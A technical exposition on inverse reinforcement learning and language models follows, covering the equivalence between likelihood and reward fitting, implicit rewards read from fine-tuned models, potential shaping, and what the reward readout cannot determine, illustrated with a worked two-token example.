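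To fit a reward, we keep the earlier reference model, set β = 1, and let the reward be $\theta$ for AB and 0 for everything else. The soft value of the prompt is $\ln(0.9 + 0.1e^{\theta})$, and the average reward of the demonstrations is $\frac{40}{130}\theta$.

| θ | Model's probability of AB | Inverse RL loss | NLL of the induced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 1.5236 |
| 1 | 0.232 | −0.1491 | 1.3745 |
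| ln 4 = 1.386 | 0.308 | −0.1642 | 1.3594 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.1446 | 1.6682 |

The last two columns differ in every row by 1.5236, the reference model's negative log-likelihood. Both are lowest at θ = ln 4, where the model writes AB as often as the demonstrators did. The last section computed these same proportions from that reward, and the policy that reward induces is exactly the one we get by counting the demonstrations.

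### The general theorem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the derivation to any environment with a fixed maximum length, any β above zero and any bounded reward. Their starting point is the cancellation in the second step above, which fails when the next state is random. The optimal policy's log-probability for an action then contains the average of the next soft value, while the transcript contains the state that in fact came next. Call the gap δ:

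$$\delta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\right].$$

It measures how much better the environment's reply was than expected. Adding up along a transcript now leaves the gaps behind:

$$J^*(r) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \delta_t = -\beta\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable score averaged over prompts, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that achieves it. The first two terms are the inverse reinforcement learning loss for one transcript, and the right-hand side is β times that transcript's negative log-likelihood.

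The first part of the theorem follows from two facts about δ. Given a state and an action, δ averages to zero regardless of which policy chose the action, because the environment's randomness does not depend on that policy. The two losses are therefore equal at the population level, when averaged over everything the demonstrator might do. If transitions are deterministic, δ is zero in every transcript, so the losses are also equal on any finite data set. The theorem compares a set of rewards with the set of policies they induce, and because several rewards can induce the same policy, it strictly matches each policy with a group of rewards.

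The result still holds when prompts are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if only the starting state (here, the prompt) is random, the likelihood equals the inverse reinforcement learning loss computed with the prompts in the data. A learner therefore averages the soft value over the training prompts and does not need to model which prompts people write.

The theorem holds whether or not the demonstrator was optimal for some reward. If no reward in the set explains the demonstrations, both methods still choose the same policy. Of the policies that rewards in the set can induce, it has the smallest forward KL divergence from the demonstrator.

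### Why an unrestricted reward adds nothing

The second part of the theorem starts from a policy. Take any policy π that gives every token some probability, and define a reward for each token by $r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. At the last token, the soft value is

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{r(s,a)/\beta} = \beta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = \beta\log 1 = 0.$$

One token earlier, there is no future value to add, so the same sum applies and the soft value is again zero. This repeats back to the prompt. The optimal policy for this reward is therefore $e^{r/\beta}$, which is π. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic because the optimal policy depends only on the reward for the current token.

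Because every soft value is zero, δ is also zero, however random the environment. The inverse reinforcement learning loss is then minus the average reward, which is β times the negative log-likelihood. So maximum likelihood over any set of policies is the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\beta\log\pi$, on finite data and under any dynamics.

In the example with β = 1, the counted policy corresponds to a reward of −0.486 for A as the first token, −0.956 for B as the first token, and −0.693 for any second token. The average reward of the 130 demonstrations is −1.359, and the loss is 1.359, which matches the likelihood figure in the table.

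For single responses, a free-form reward therefore can't find anything that next-token training misses. If the reward can be any function of the prefix and the next token, every policy with nonzero probabilities is optimal for some reward, and every reward leads to such a policy, so searching over rewards is equivalent to searching over policies. Both methods arrive at the next-token frequencies in the demonstrations, but the reward learner has to solve a planning problem that the likelihood learner avoids. In robotics, the usual advantage of inverse reinforcement learning is access to the environment, which lets the learner work out the consequences of actions that no demonstration contains. That access doesn't help with language models, because the only consequence of a token is a longer prefix, which an ordinary language model already conditions on.

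The proof requires bounded log-probabilities. If the data contained no AB, counting would give B after A a probability of zero and a reward of minus infinity. No finite reward reaches that optimum, but sufficiently negative rewards come as close as desired. A language model can't reach it either, because its output layer gives every token a probability above zero.

### When a tool replies

Suppose a tool succeeds half of the time, the soft value is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and the training log contains ten calls, of which seven succeeded. The expected value of a call is 0.5, so δ is +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. The average of δ over the log is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, so β times the negative log-likelihood exceeds the inverse reinforcement learning loss by 0.2 per call. Such a log is not unusual, since the tool would succeed at least seven times in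 ten calls about 17% of the time.

A constant gap of 0.2 would do no harm. But the gap depends on the reward, because the soft values do. To see the effect, suppose the log has 20 transcripts. In ten, the demonstrator called the tool, with the seven successes above, and in the other ten the demonstrator answered at once. Let a success be worth θ and everything else nothing, with β = 1. The call has a value of θ/2, so the model calls the tool with probability $e^{\theta/2}/(1+e^{\theta/2})$. The two losses are

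$$L_{\text{IRL}} = \ln(1+e^{\theta/2}) - 0.35\,\theta, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = \ln(1+e^{\theta/2}) - 0.25\,\theta.$$

Likelihood is highest at θ = 0, where the model calls the tool half the time, as the demonstrator did. Inverse reinforcement learning instead gives θ = 1.69, where the model calls the tool 70% of the time. Successes appeared in 35% of the transcripts, and the model can match that rate only by calling the tool more often. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore fits the demonstrator's luck as a preference for success.

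Adding a separate reward $c$ for the call itself makes matters worse. Raising θ by 1 and lowering $c$ by 0.5 leaves the policy unchanged but cuts the inverse reinforcement learning loss by 0.1. The learner can repeat this forever, so the loss has no minimum. This violates a condition that Ziebart and colleagues stated in 2010, that some policy must be able to achieve the averages in the data. A policy that calls the tool in half of the transcripts can't average successes in 35% of them, because the tool works only half of the time. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the demonstrator's choices from the log and the tool's behaviour from the known probabilities. Here, this gives a success rate of 25% and restores the likelihood fit.

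More data also typically makes the average δ smaller, from about 0.16 for ten calls to 0.016 for a thousand. Gleave and Toyer's derivation relies on this when it treats a large set of demonstrations as if it followed the true transition probabilities exactly.

Like a tool's output, a user's next message is text the model could not choose. A long conversation has usually occurred only once, so the log contains only one of the replies the user might have sent. The δ for that message can be large, and only averaging across many conversations cancels it. Ordinary SFT avoids this problem if its loss covers only the assistant's tokens and treats the rest as context, because it is then maximum likelihood over policies and the myopic rewards apply. If developers include the tool outputs in the loss, the tree is deterministic again and the equivalence is exact, but it now applies to the assistant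 and the tools as a single author. The inferred reward then explains the tools' replies as though the assistant had chosen them.

### Convexity and its loss

In a deterministic environment, the loss is the soft value minus the average reward of the demonstrations. The soft value is convex in the reward and the average reward is linear in it, so the loss is convex, as Ziebart and colleagues observed in 2008. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, which makes it safe to minimize the loss by gradient descent.

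When transitions are random, the likelihood also contains δ, which subtracts the soft values of outcomes that might have occurred. Subtracting a convex function can destroy convexity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a case with two steps. The agent first chooses a safe action that always leads to state $y$ or a gamble that leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. In either state it can then take an action worth $\theta_x$ or $\theta_y$, or one worth nothing. The data consist of one transcript, in which the agent gambled, reached $y$ and took the action worth $\theta_y$. With β = 1 the negative log-likelihood is

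$$V_1 + \tfrac12 V(y) - \tfrac12 V(x) - \theta_y,$$

where $V_1$ is the soft value at the start. The term $-\tfrac12 V(x)$ comes from the outcome that did not happen.

| θ_x | θ_y | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.480 |

The middle row is the midpoint of the other two, and its loss is higher than both. A convex function can't do that.

The inverse reinforcement learning loss is convex in every environment, but it also depends on chance outcomes in the environment, as in the tool example. The likelihood loss excludes them and uses data more efficiently, but nobody knows whether its minimum over rewards can be found efficiently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method has both advantages. Losing convexity matters less for neural networks, because their training losses are already non-convex in the weights.

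### Rewards built from a few features

The equivalence still holds when the reward is restricted, but maximum likelihood is then limited to the policies that the restricted reward can induce. Suppose the reward is θ times the number of As in the response, with an entropy bonus and β = 1. The induced policy writes A with the same probability at both positions, whatever came first. The 130 demonstrations contain 145 As in 260 tokens, so the best fit gives A a probability of 0.558, with θ = 0.232. Its negative log-likelihood is 1.373, compared with 1.359 for the policy fitted by counting. The restricted fit matches the average number of As but not the equal split between A and B at the second position.

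In return, a small class needs less data. With $d$ features and $n$ demonstrations, the average excess KL divergence is about $d/(2n)$ when transitions are deterministic and the features can express the demonstrator's reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour start from this classical approximation and prove a bound of the same order, $d/n$, that holds with high probability once $n$ is large enough. Counting has three free features here, because the four response probabilities must add to one, so its typical error at 130 demonstrations is about 3/260 = 0.0115. A single correct feature, such as the reward for AB above, has an error of about 0.0038. The number of As is a wrong feature and adds a permanent error of 0.0135, so it beats counting only below about 75 demonstrations.

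If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, even if the learner has the weights wrong. Ziebart and colleagues could also use one set of weights for trips with different destinations, much as one reward can serve many prompts. Fine-tuning shares parameters across prompts too, but it doesn't require the shared part to represent a preference.

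Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude from the comparison that inverse reinforcement learning suits a demonstrator whose reward is simple but whose policy is hard to write down, and that direct imitation suits the opposite case. This rule ignores computation, which is the main obstacle for text. With a restricted reward, the soft values are no longer all zero, so each evaluation of the loss needs a sum over all possible continuations. Ziebart and colleagues could compute this sum exactly on the Pittsburgh road network, but they still limited it to a fixed set of reasonably good routes to save time.

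## Reading the implicit reward out of a fine-tuned model

A free-form reward can be computed without summing over continuations. The optimal policy has a closed form, and solving that for the reward expresses it directly in terms of the probabilities of the fine-tuned model and the reference model. Researchers call the result the implicit reward.

### Subtracting log-probabilities

The calculation starts with a fine-tuned model $\pi$, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a response to score. Both models run over the prompt and the response, and each gives a log-probability for every token given the true tokens before it. Subtract the reference model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's at each token, add up the differences and multiply by β:

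$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This takes one pass through each model and no sampling.

Suppose that $\pi$ is the KL-regularized optimum for some reward $r$. The token-by-token form of the optimal policy then gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

Each token's score is its reward plus the change in soft value that it causes. Over a whole response the intermediate soft values cancel as before, leaving

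$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x).$$

The offset $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the scores of two such responses gives their exact difference in reward. The offset varies between prompts, so this doesn't work for responses to different prompts. The next section covers this and other ambiguities.

In the two-token example, the policy that is optimal when AB earns ln 4 is also the one that maximum likelihood found by counting the 130 demonstrations. Scoring it against the original reference model, with β = 1, gives:

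| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.208 | −0.470 | −0.262 | 0 |
| AB | 0.208 | 0.916 | 1.124 | 1.386 |
| BA | −0.262 | 0 | −0.262 | 0 |
| BB | −0.262 | 0 | −0.262 | 0 |

Every sum equals the reward minus ln 1.3 (0.262). For AB, this is 0.208 + 0.916 = 1.124 = ln 4 − ln 1.3. The opening A scores 0.208, even though the reward came only at the end, because AB is still possible after it, which raises the soft value from 0.262 to 0.470. An opening B scores −0.262 because it rules AB out, and nothing written after it changes the sum. A second A scores −0.470 because it also rules AB out, which lowers the soft value from 0.470 to 0.

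The same thing can happen in real models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on demonstrations and used a checkpoint from halfway through the training as the reference. They then scored two answers to a question about overtime pay, one correct and one in which they had changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 and carried the mistake through to the total. The "2" before the decimal point and the wrong total got low scores, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a summarization model trained on preferences, where a salary altered from $38,000 to $250,000 stood out. Both groups planted the errors themselves and showed only a few examples, so we don't know how often the readout finds the faulty token.

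Each score includes a change in soft value, so the running total partway through a response includes a forecast of how the response will turn out. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses token scores from a preference-trained model in this way to abandon weak responses before they are complete.

### The language model as a soft Q-function

The readout gives a reward for any pair of models, but it does not show how a single network could hold Q-values. For this, Rafailov and colleagues use a Q-function that includes the reference model's log-probability:

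$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) + V(s').$$

On the token tree, each reward has exactly one optimal Q-function and each Q-function belongs to exactly one reward. Suppose two different rewards had the same Q-function. Working back from the ends of the responses, we would reach a first token where the rewards differ. All the rewards after that token agree, so the soft value after it is the same in both cases, and the two Q-values must differ there, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, we can get a reward from any table of Q-values by subtracting the next soft value and the reference term from each entry. The argument relies on a response never returning to an earlier prefix.

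A language model assigns each possible next token a number called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A Boltzmann policy does the same to Q-values divided by β. The logits of any language model, multiplied by β, are therefore the optimal Q-values for some reward.

In the example, the Q-values at the prompt are −0.223 for A and −0.693 for B. Exponentiating them gives 0.8 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum, 1.3, gives the policy's probabilities, 0.615 and 0.385. A network with logits of 4.777 and 4.307 would have the same probabilities. Its corresponding reward is 5 higher for either opening token, which doesn't change the preference between them.

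Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, extend this reading to SFT. They set the softmax probabilities equal to those of the Boltzmann policy and solve for the logit:

$$\ell(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta} + C(s),$$

where $C(s)$ depends on the prefix but not on the next token. The proof does not use the SFT loss, so it entitles us to describe a fine-tuned model as a Q-function but is no evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to estimate returns.

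The unknown $C(s)$ does not affect the log ratio, because it cancels when the model normalizes its probabilities. It matters if we want the soft value, which we would calculate by exponentiating the logits, adding them up and taking the logarithm. In the example this gives 0.262 for the first set of logits and 5.262 for the second. Wang and colleagues assume that $C(s)$ differs less than the soft value does between most pairs of prefixes.

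To test this assumption indirectly, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on four parts of a data set and added two other chat models. They split solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps, calculated the value after each step from each model's logits, and compared the models' rankings. The rankings correlated positively for every pair of models, and almost perfectly among the four fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B.

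That is weak support. The four models started from the same pretrained network, so they would also agree if the ranking came mostly from a $C(s)$ they inherited from it. The positive correlations with the other models are harder to explain this way, but any shared tendency, such as larger logits after certain kinds of token, could produce them. A more direct test would be whether steps with high values lead to correct answers more often.

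### What the reference changes

The fine-tuned model in the example gives AA and AB the same probability, 0.308. Whether AB has the higher implicit reward depends on the reference. The next table compares three references, with β = 1. The halfway checkpoint is the β = 2 policy from the earlier temperature table, used as a stand-in for a model partway through training.

| Reference | AA | AB | BA and BB, each | AB minus AA |
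|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.262 | 1.124 | −0.262 | 1.386 |
| Halfway checkpoint | −0.167 | 0.526 | −0.167 | 0.693 |
| Uniform | 0.208 | 0.208 | −0.262 | 0 |

All three rows are correct because each reward is measured relative to its own reference, as in the earlier comparison of KL and entropy regularization. Relative to the original model, AB needed a reward of ln 4 to become as likely as AA. With a uniform reference, AA and AB have equal rewards because the fine-tuned model gives them equal probabilities.

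With the original model as the reference, the reward describes what fine-tuning changed. With a uniform reference, it also includes everything the model learned in pretraining, so in a real model most of it would reflect spelling, grammar and common phrases. Using a checkpoint from partway through fine-tuning as the reference leaves out whatever the model learned before that point. In the example this halves every difference in reward, but real training is unlikely to change them all at the same rate. If a model learned the format of an answer early and its content later, using a checkpoint from halfway through would mostly remove the format from the reward.

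Li and colleagues tried checkpoints from different stages of SFT as the reference and judged each by the quality of a model trained on the resulting reward. A checkpoint from about halfway worked best. They suggest that an early reference makes the rewards large and noisy, and that a late one leaves too little difference between it and the fine-tuned model. Their test shows which reference gives a useful training signal, but not which one recovers what the writers wanted.

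The two models need not have any training in common. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model is the reward-trained version of any other, for a suitable reward. They calculated the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, scoring every token the models share as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. Llama was not actually made by training Gemma, so the reward only describes how the two models differ.

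*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) computes the same log ratio between an instruction-tuned model and its base model, and treats a high score as a sign that a machine wrote the text. In statistics, the log ratio is the standard measure of how strongly a sample supports one source over another. A high implicit reward therefore means that a response is more likely under the fine-tuned model than under the reference, and concluding that the response is good requires a further assumption.

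### Tokens that neither model would write

Log ratios can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. If the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the fine-tuned model gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, several times larger than any score in the example, though neither model is likely to write the token. Christian and colleagues found that such junk tokens crowded out meaningful ones, so they multiplied each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities.

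To compare this weighted score with seven alternatives, including the plain log ratio, they fine-tuned Gemma on 360 prompt-and-answer pairs that taught it to name one of ten authority-related words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", as the best thing ever. They then checked which scores ranked those ten words highest on new prompts. With the prompt format from training, four of the eight scores recovered all ten words, but the plain log ratio did not. With a different format, the weighted score tied for best.

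The weighting makes it easier to find what changed, but the weighted scores are no longer the implicit reward, because inserting them into the closed form would not give back the fine-tuned model.

### Length

The simplest way to read out the reward uses the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities without a reference model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) states formally that every language model defines a reward through the log-probabilities it gives to responses. But a log-probability is never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each score −6.9, and twenty score −13.9. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the end-of-sequence token is always at least as probable as any other token, so the highest-scoring response ends immediately.

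The bias comes from how one uses the score. The last section showed that a reward of $\beta\log\pi$ with an entropy bonus of weight β has π as its optimum, so the responses keep their usual lengths. Without the bonus, the optimum is the single most probable response, which is often short. Li and colleagues trained with almost no regularization, at a KL weight of 0.00001. When they used raw log-probabilities as the reward, the models won fewer than half of their comparisons with the SFT model in 11 of 12 tests. When they used the checkpoint as a baseline, the models won more than half in all 12.

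A baseline helps because the two models give most tokens similar probabilities. If both give a probability of 0.5 to each of a hundred tokens, those tokens add −69 to the raw score and nothing to the log ratio. But the baseline has to be a good language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform baseline gives each token a log-probability of −10.8. Subtracting this adds 10.8 per token, so the score favors long responses instead of short ones.

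Even a good baseline leaves some of the bias. For responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, the average log ratio at each token is the reverse KL divergence at that position, which is positive wherever the models differ, so the total tends to rise with length. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average is minus the forward KL divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues show, so the total tends to fall. In the example, the two averages are 0.164 and −0.124.

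Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed the upward drift in *LaSeR*. They sampled 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem from a model trained with reinforcement learning, using its base model as the reference. The running total rose with length in all 32, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher scores. Wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones, so the readout is an unreliable guide to correctness.

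The drift also implies that the model's implicit reward includes something besides correctness. If the model were the KL-regularized optimum for a reward that checks only the final answer, the 32 totals would take just two values, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones, whatever their length.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring a single extra token after the end of the solution. They train the model so that this token's log ratio, times β, matches an answer checker's verdict. The reference model gives the token a probability of about $e^{-23}$, so Z is almost exactly 1 and the offset disappears too. On mathematics benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored its own solutions about as well as a 72-billion-parameter reward model did. But they trained the model to encode the reward, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a similar signal.

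### Reading a model that had no KL term

The derivation starts from a policy that maximizes reward minus β times a KL penalty. The SFT loss contains no reward, β or reference model, so reading a reward out of an SFT model requires choosing both β and a reference model.

β sets the units. With β = 2 instead of 1, the reward of AB in the example would be 2.773 instead of 1.386, and the optimal policy would be the same. An SFT model can therefore show that one difference in reward is twice as large as another, but it cannot show how large either is.

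Choosing the reference requires a stronger assumption. In the derivation by Wang and colleagues, the reference model's log-probability is a constant in the SFT objective, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The base model affects SFT only as the starting point, and with enough data, training and capacity the result would not depend on it. When we use the base model as the reference, we assume that the writers of the demonstrations chose words as the base model would, except that they preferred higher reward. People don't write that way, but the assumption is a convention for separating what is distinctive about the demonstrations from what they share with ordinary text.

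Wang and colleagues also describe SFT as a search through pairs of rewards and their optimal policies. The policy starts at the reference, which is optimal for a constant reward, and each update changes the policy and the reward together. This description is accurate, but it applies equally to any other way of training the model, because the readout defines the reward from the policy.

Because the SFT loss has no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, they recommend smaller training steps. They cut the SFT learning rate from the usual 0.00002 to 0.000005 for Llama-3-8B and to 0.000001 for Mistral-7B, then gave both models the same preference training as before. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. This fits their account, but a lower learning rate differs from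 a KL penalty because it limits how far training gets without changing the optimum of the loss. It may also help for other reasons, such as less memorization.

The demonstrations also constrain the model only at the prefixes they contain. Suppose every response in the example's data began with A. Fine-tuning would make an opening B very rare, and the readout would give it a large negative score. The tokens after B would never appear in training, and if the model's predictions there stayed the same, those tokens would score zero. They would also score zero if the demonstrators had written many responses beginning with B and continued them as the base model does.

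## What the reward readout cannot determine

A reward readout gives one number for each token, but many other rewards would have produced the same model. Sampling more text from the model cannot distinguish between them, since they all predict the same text. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but some of it undermines common uses of the readout, such as comparing responses to different prompts or deciding which token deserves credit.

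### Four rewards, one policy

With the example's reference model, every reward in this table has the same optimal policy, which generates AA and AB with probability 0.308 each and BA and BB with probability 0.192 each.

| Reward | β | AA | AB | BA and BB, each | Soft value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 4 for AB | 1 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.262 |
| The same, plus 5 for every response | 1 | 5 | 6.386 | 5 | 5.262 |
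| Token log ratios | 1 | −0.262 | 1.124 | −0.262 | 0 |
| 2 ln 4 for AB | 2 | 0 | 2.773 | 0 | 0.525 |

A reader can check a row by subtracting the soft value from each reward and dividing by β. Every row gives 1.124 for AB and −0.262 for the other responses. These are the log ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference probabilities.

Adding 5 to every response's reward doesn't change the model's probabilities, because adding a constant $c$ multiplies both the numerator of the closed form and $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, and the two factors cancel. The constant can differ between prompts, since the model normalizes its probabilities separately for each one.

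Doubling both the reward and β also has no effect, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units.

The token log ratios sum to the original reward up to a constant difference of 0.262. But the log ratios give reward at each token, while the original reward comes only at the end. We need potential shaping to show that this difference in timing doesn't matter.

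### Potential shaping

Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each prefix, with Φ = 0 for finished responses, and change the reward of each token to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Working back from the ends of the responses shows that the policy stays the same. Suppose that the new soft value of the next prefix is $V(s') - \Phi(s')$, which is true at the end, where both terms are zero. Then

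$$Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + V(s') - \Phi(s') = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every token's Q-value at the prefix falls by the same amount, so the soft value falls by that amount too, and the same argument applies one token earlier. The policy depends only on $Q - V$, so it does not change. Over a whole response, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, which is constant for that prompt.

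In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping rewards, which are added to guide a learning agent, preserve the optimal policy if they are differences of a potential. Any other shaping reward can lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment. The theorem covers agents that maximize reward without a KL penalty. For those agents, multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policy, but with a KL penalty β has to change as well to preserve it.

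The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and point out that using the value function as the potential makes the new value function zero. In the KL-regularized case, the log-ratio reward is the original reward shaped by its soft value.

When responses can differ in length, adding the same positive number to every token's reward raises the total more for longer responses, so the policy comes to favour them. The change is therefore not potential shaping.

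### The exact set

Nothing except potential shaping leaves every next-token probability unchanged when β is fixed. Suppose that rewards $r$ and $r'$, with soft values $V$ and $V'$, give the same policy. Both must then reproduce the same log ratio for every token:

$$r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s) = r'(s,a) + V'(s') - V'(s).$$

Rearranging this shows that $r'$ is $r$ shaped by the potential $V - V'$.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general version, which allows random transitions and discounting. If we choose any soft value $v(s)$ for each prefix, exactly one reward has those soft values and the given policy as its optimum. For text with a reference model, that reward is

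$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + v(s) - v(s').$$

The example has three unfinished prefixes (the prompt, A and B) with two possible next tokens at each, so a reward consists of six numbers. The policy determines only three of them, because the two probabilities at each prefix must add to one. The other three are the soft values, about which the policy gives no information. A real response has one undetermined soft value for each of its tokens.

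Setting all the soft values to zero gives the reward in the set that needs the least calculation. It consists of the log ratios or, with an entropy bonus instead of a reference model, the myopic reward β log π. Van der Laan and colleagues prove as a lemma that this valid reward differs from the true one only by shaping with the true soft value.

Random transitions add another ambiguity. If a search returns a useful result half the time, a reward of 1 for a useful result and 0 otherwise leads to the same choices as a reward of 0.5 for every search. Cao and colleagues therefore write the reward as a function of the state and action alone, averaging over what happens next.

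In an appendix, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the characterization from finite to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. They show that two rewards produce the same distribution of transcripts exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus arbitrary changes to steps that the optimal policy takes with probability zero. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but language models can still have such steps because software can ban a token and the model never receives some prompts.

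Suppose software forbids B as the opening token in the example. The model then always begins with A, whatever the rewards for BA and BB. If both rewards were 0, lifting the ban would raise the probability of an opening B to 0.385. If both were 1,000, the model would almost always begin with B. We cannot distinguish these two cases using transcripts collected during the ban. Likewise, we cannot determine the rewards of completions whose prefixes are missing from the demonstrations.

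### Rewards, Q-functions and policies

Rewards and Q-functions on the token tree correspond one to one, but many Q-functions give the same policy. Adding the same amount, such as $-\Phi(s)$, to every Q-value at a prefix $s$ leaves the softmax unchanged. A policy therefore determines the Q-function only up to one constant per prefix, and each choice of these constants gives a different reward.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the potential.

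### Credit for single tokens

The following table gives three rewards that all lead to the example's policy with β = 1. In one, the reward for writing A is always 0, one uses the log ratios, and in one, the reward for writing B is always 0. In all three, the reward for a token that follows an opening B is 0.

| Rule | Opening A | Opening B | A after A | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
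| Log ratios | 0.208 | −0.262 | −0.470 | 0.916 |
| B always earns 0 | 1.386 | 0 | −1.386 | 0 |

AB is worth 1.386 more than AA under each rule, but the rules assign the reward to different tokens. If A earns nothing, the final B earns the full 1.386. If B earns nothing, the opening A earns 1.386 and a second A loses it. We cannot determine from the policy which of these the writer intended.

The log ratio equals $(Q - V)/\beta$, which is the same for every reward in the set, and it measures how much a token improves or worsens the prospects of the response. Calling this number the token's reward is arbitrary. Li and colleagues found low scores on planted errors. Those scores showed where the fine-tuned model and its reference assigned different probabilities to the text, which can help to locate a mistake. They did not show that the writers of the demonstrations would have penalized the planted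 error instead of the wrong answer that followed from it.

Treating log ratios as rewards means assuming that the writer is myopic. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods rely on this assumption implicitly.

### Different prompts

Scores cannot be compared across prompts because each prompt has its own constant. Suppose a second prompt asks for something the model cannot do, so every response earns −3. Because all the rewards are equal, the policy stays at the reference model and every log ratio is 0. These useless responses score higher than AA in the original example, which earns 0 but has a score of −0.262. A developer who used one cut-off to filter responses to many prompts could keep the useless responses and discard AA.

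The missing constant, β log Z, is large when the reference model often writes some high-reward responses, so subtracting it removes part of the information needed to compare rewards across prompts.

### Comparing policies and changing the environment

The readout is more reliable for comparing two policies on the same prompts. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log of the observed policy gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor (the weight given to later rewards) stay the same. Shaping changes every policy's average total by the same amount, so the change cancels in the difference. In the example, the average reward is 0.427 for the optimal policy and 0.139 for the reference model. Their average log ratios are 0.164 and −0.124, so the difference is 0.288 by either measure.

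The rewards also give the same predictions when options are removed. If a filter forbids B after A and the model adjusts by planning ahead, all three rewards in the credit table predict that the probability of an opening A falls from 0.615 to 0.444. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the predictions match for any restriction on the available actions and for changes of temperature.

Changes to what follows an action are different. Suppose that a filter rewrites half of all opening As as Bs before the model continues, and that developers retrain the model under this filter. The three rewards now disagree about how often the new optimal policy begins with A:

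| Rule | Probability of choosing A, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| A always earns 0 | 0.615 | 0.558 |
| Log ratios | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| B always earns 0 | 0.615 | 0.717 |

If the rewards belong to the token the model chose, the shaping terms for choosing A are based on the prefix A. With the filter, choosing A leads to the prefix B half of the time, so these terms no longer cancel. If the rewards belong to the resulting text, the shaping terms follow the actual prefix, and all three rules give 0.558. Data collected without the filter cannot show which case is correct, because the chosen token and the resulting text were always the same.

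A search tool that starts returning different results changes the environment in the same way, as does software that shortens a long conversation by cutting earlier messages. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that models fitted to people's decisions under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions change with the policy. Any reward in the set can reproduce behaviour under the old conditions, but predicting behaviour under new ones requires the actual reward.

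### What would narrow the set

Additional assumptions or data can narrow the set of rewards consistent with the model. If a developer trained the model with a KL penalty, β is known, which fixes the scale of the reward.

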